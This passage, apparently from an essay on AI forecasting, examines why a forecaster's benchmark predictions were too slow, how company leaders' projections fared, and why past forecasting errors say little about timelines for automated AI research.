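Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, his two misses on the panel, were both much too slow. He had expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but it came close to that score more than three years early. Progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to predict such progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

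Todd also explains his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. Forecasters who respond to METR's estimate by assuming that Anthropic's pace will fall halfway back to normal would be repeating his mistake, unless they have a specific reason to expect a slowdown.

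The record supports one of Mowshowitz's points, that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Forecasters who heavily discounted their statements therefore discarded useful information.

The table is much weaker evidence about 2027. A single unexpectedly fast trend probably explains most of the misses, so eighteen months of errors in the same direction may amount to one surprise rather than six. Most of the measures also concern tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI has improved fastest. The cautious forecasters did well on slower-moving outcomes. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

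Some AI forecasts have also been too fast. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at a 2016 survey of AI experts. Of the milestones whose timing the magazine could judge, the experts had expected six too early and six too late, and only one result fell outside their 90% range (AI had still not beaten people at the video game Angry Birds). The *AI 2027* scenario underestimated revenue, but Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it and found it too fast overall.

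None of these scored forecasts concerned anything like a SAR. Todd could compare predicted benchmark scores with real ones within months, but nobody has seen a company automate its own research, so there is no record of how early or late forecasts of it tend to be.

Todd says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. The AI Futures Project adopted a faster trend for time horizons in April. Forecasters who have already made that correction shouldn't shorten their timelines again just because other people's earlier forecasts were too slow.
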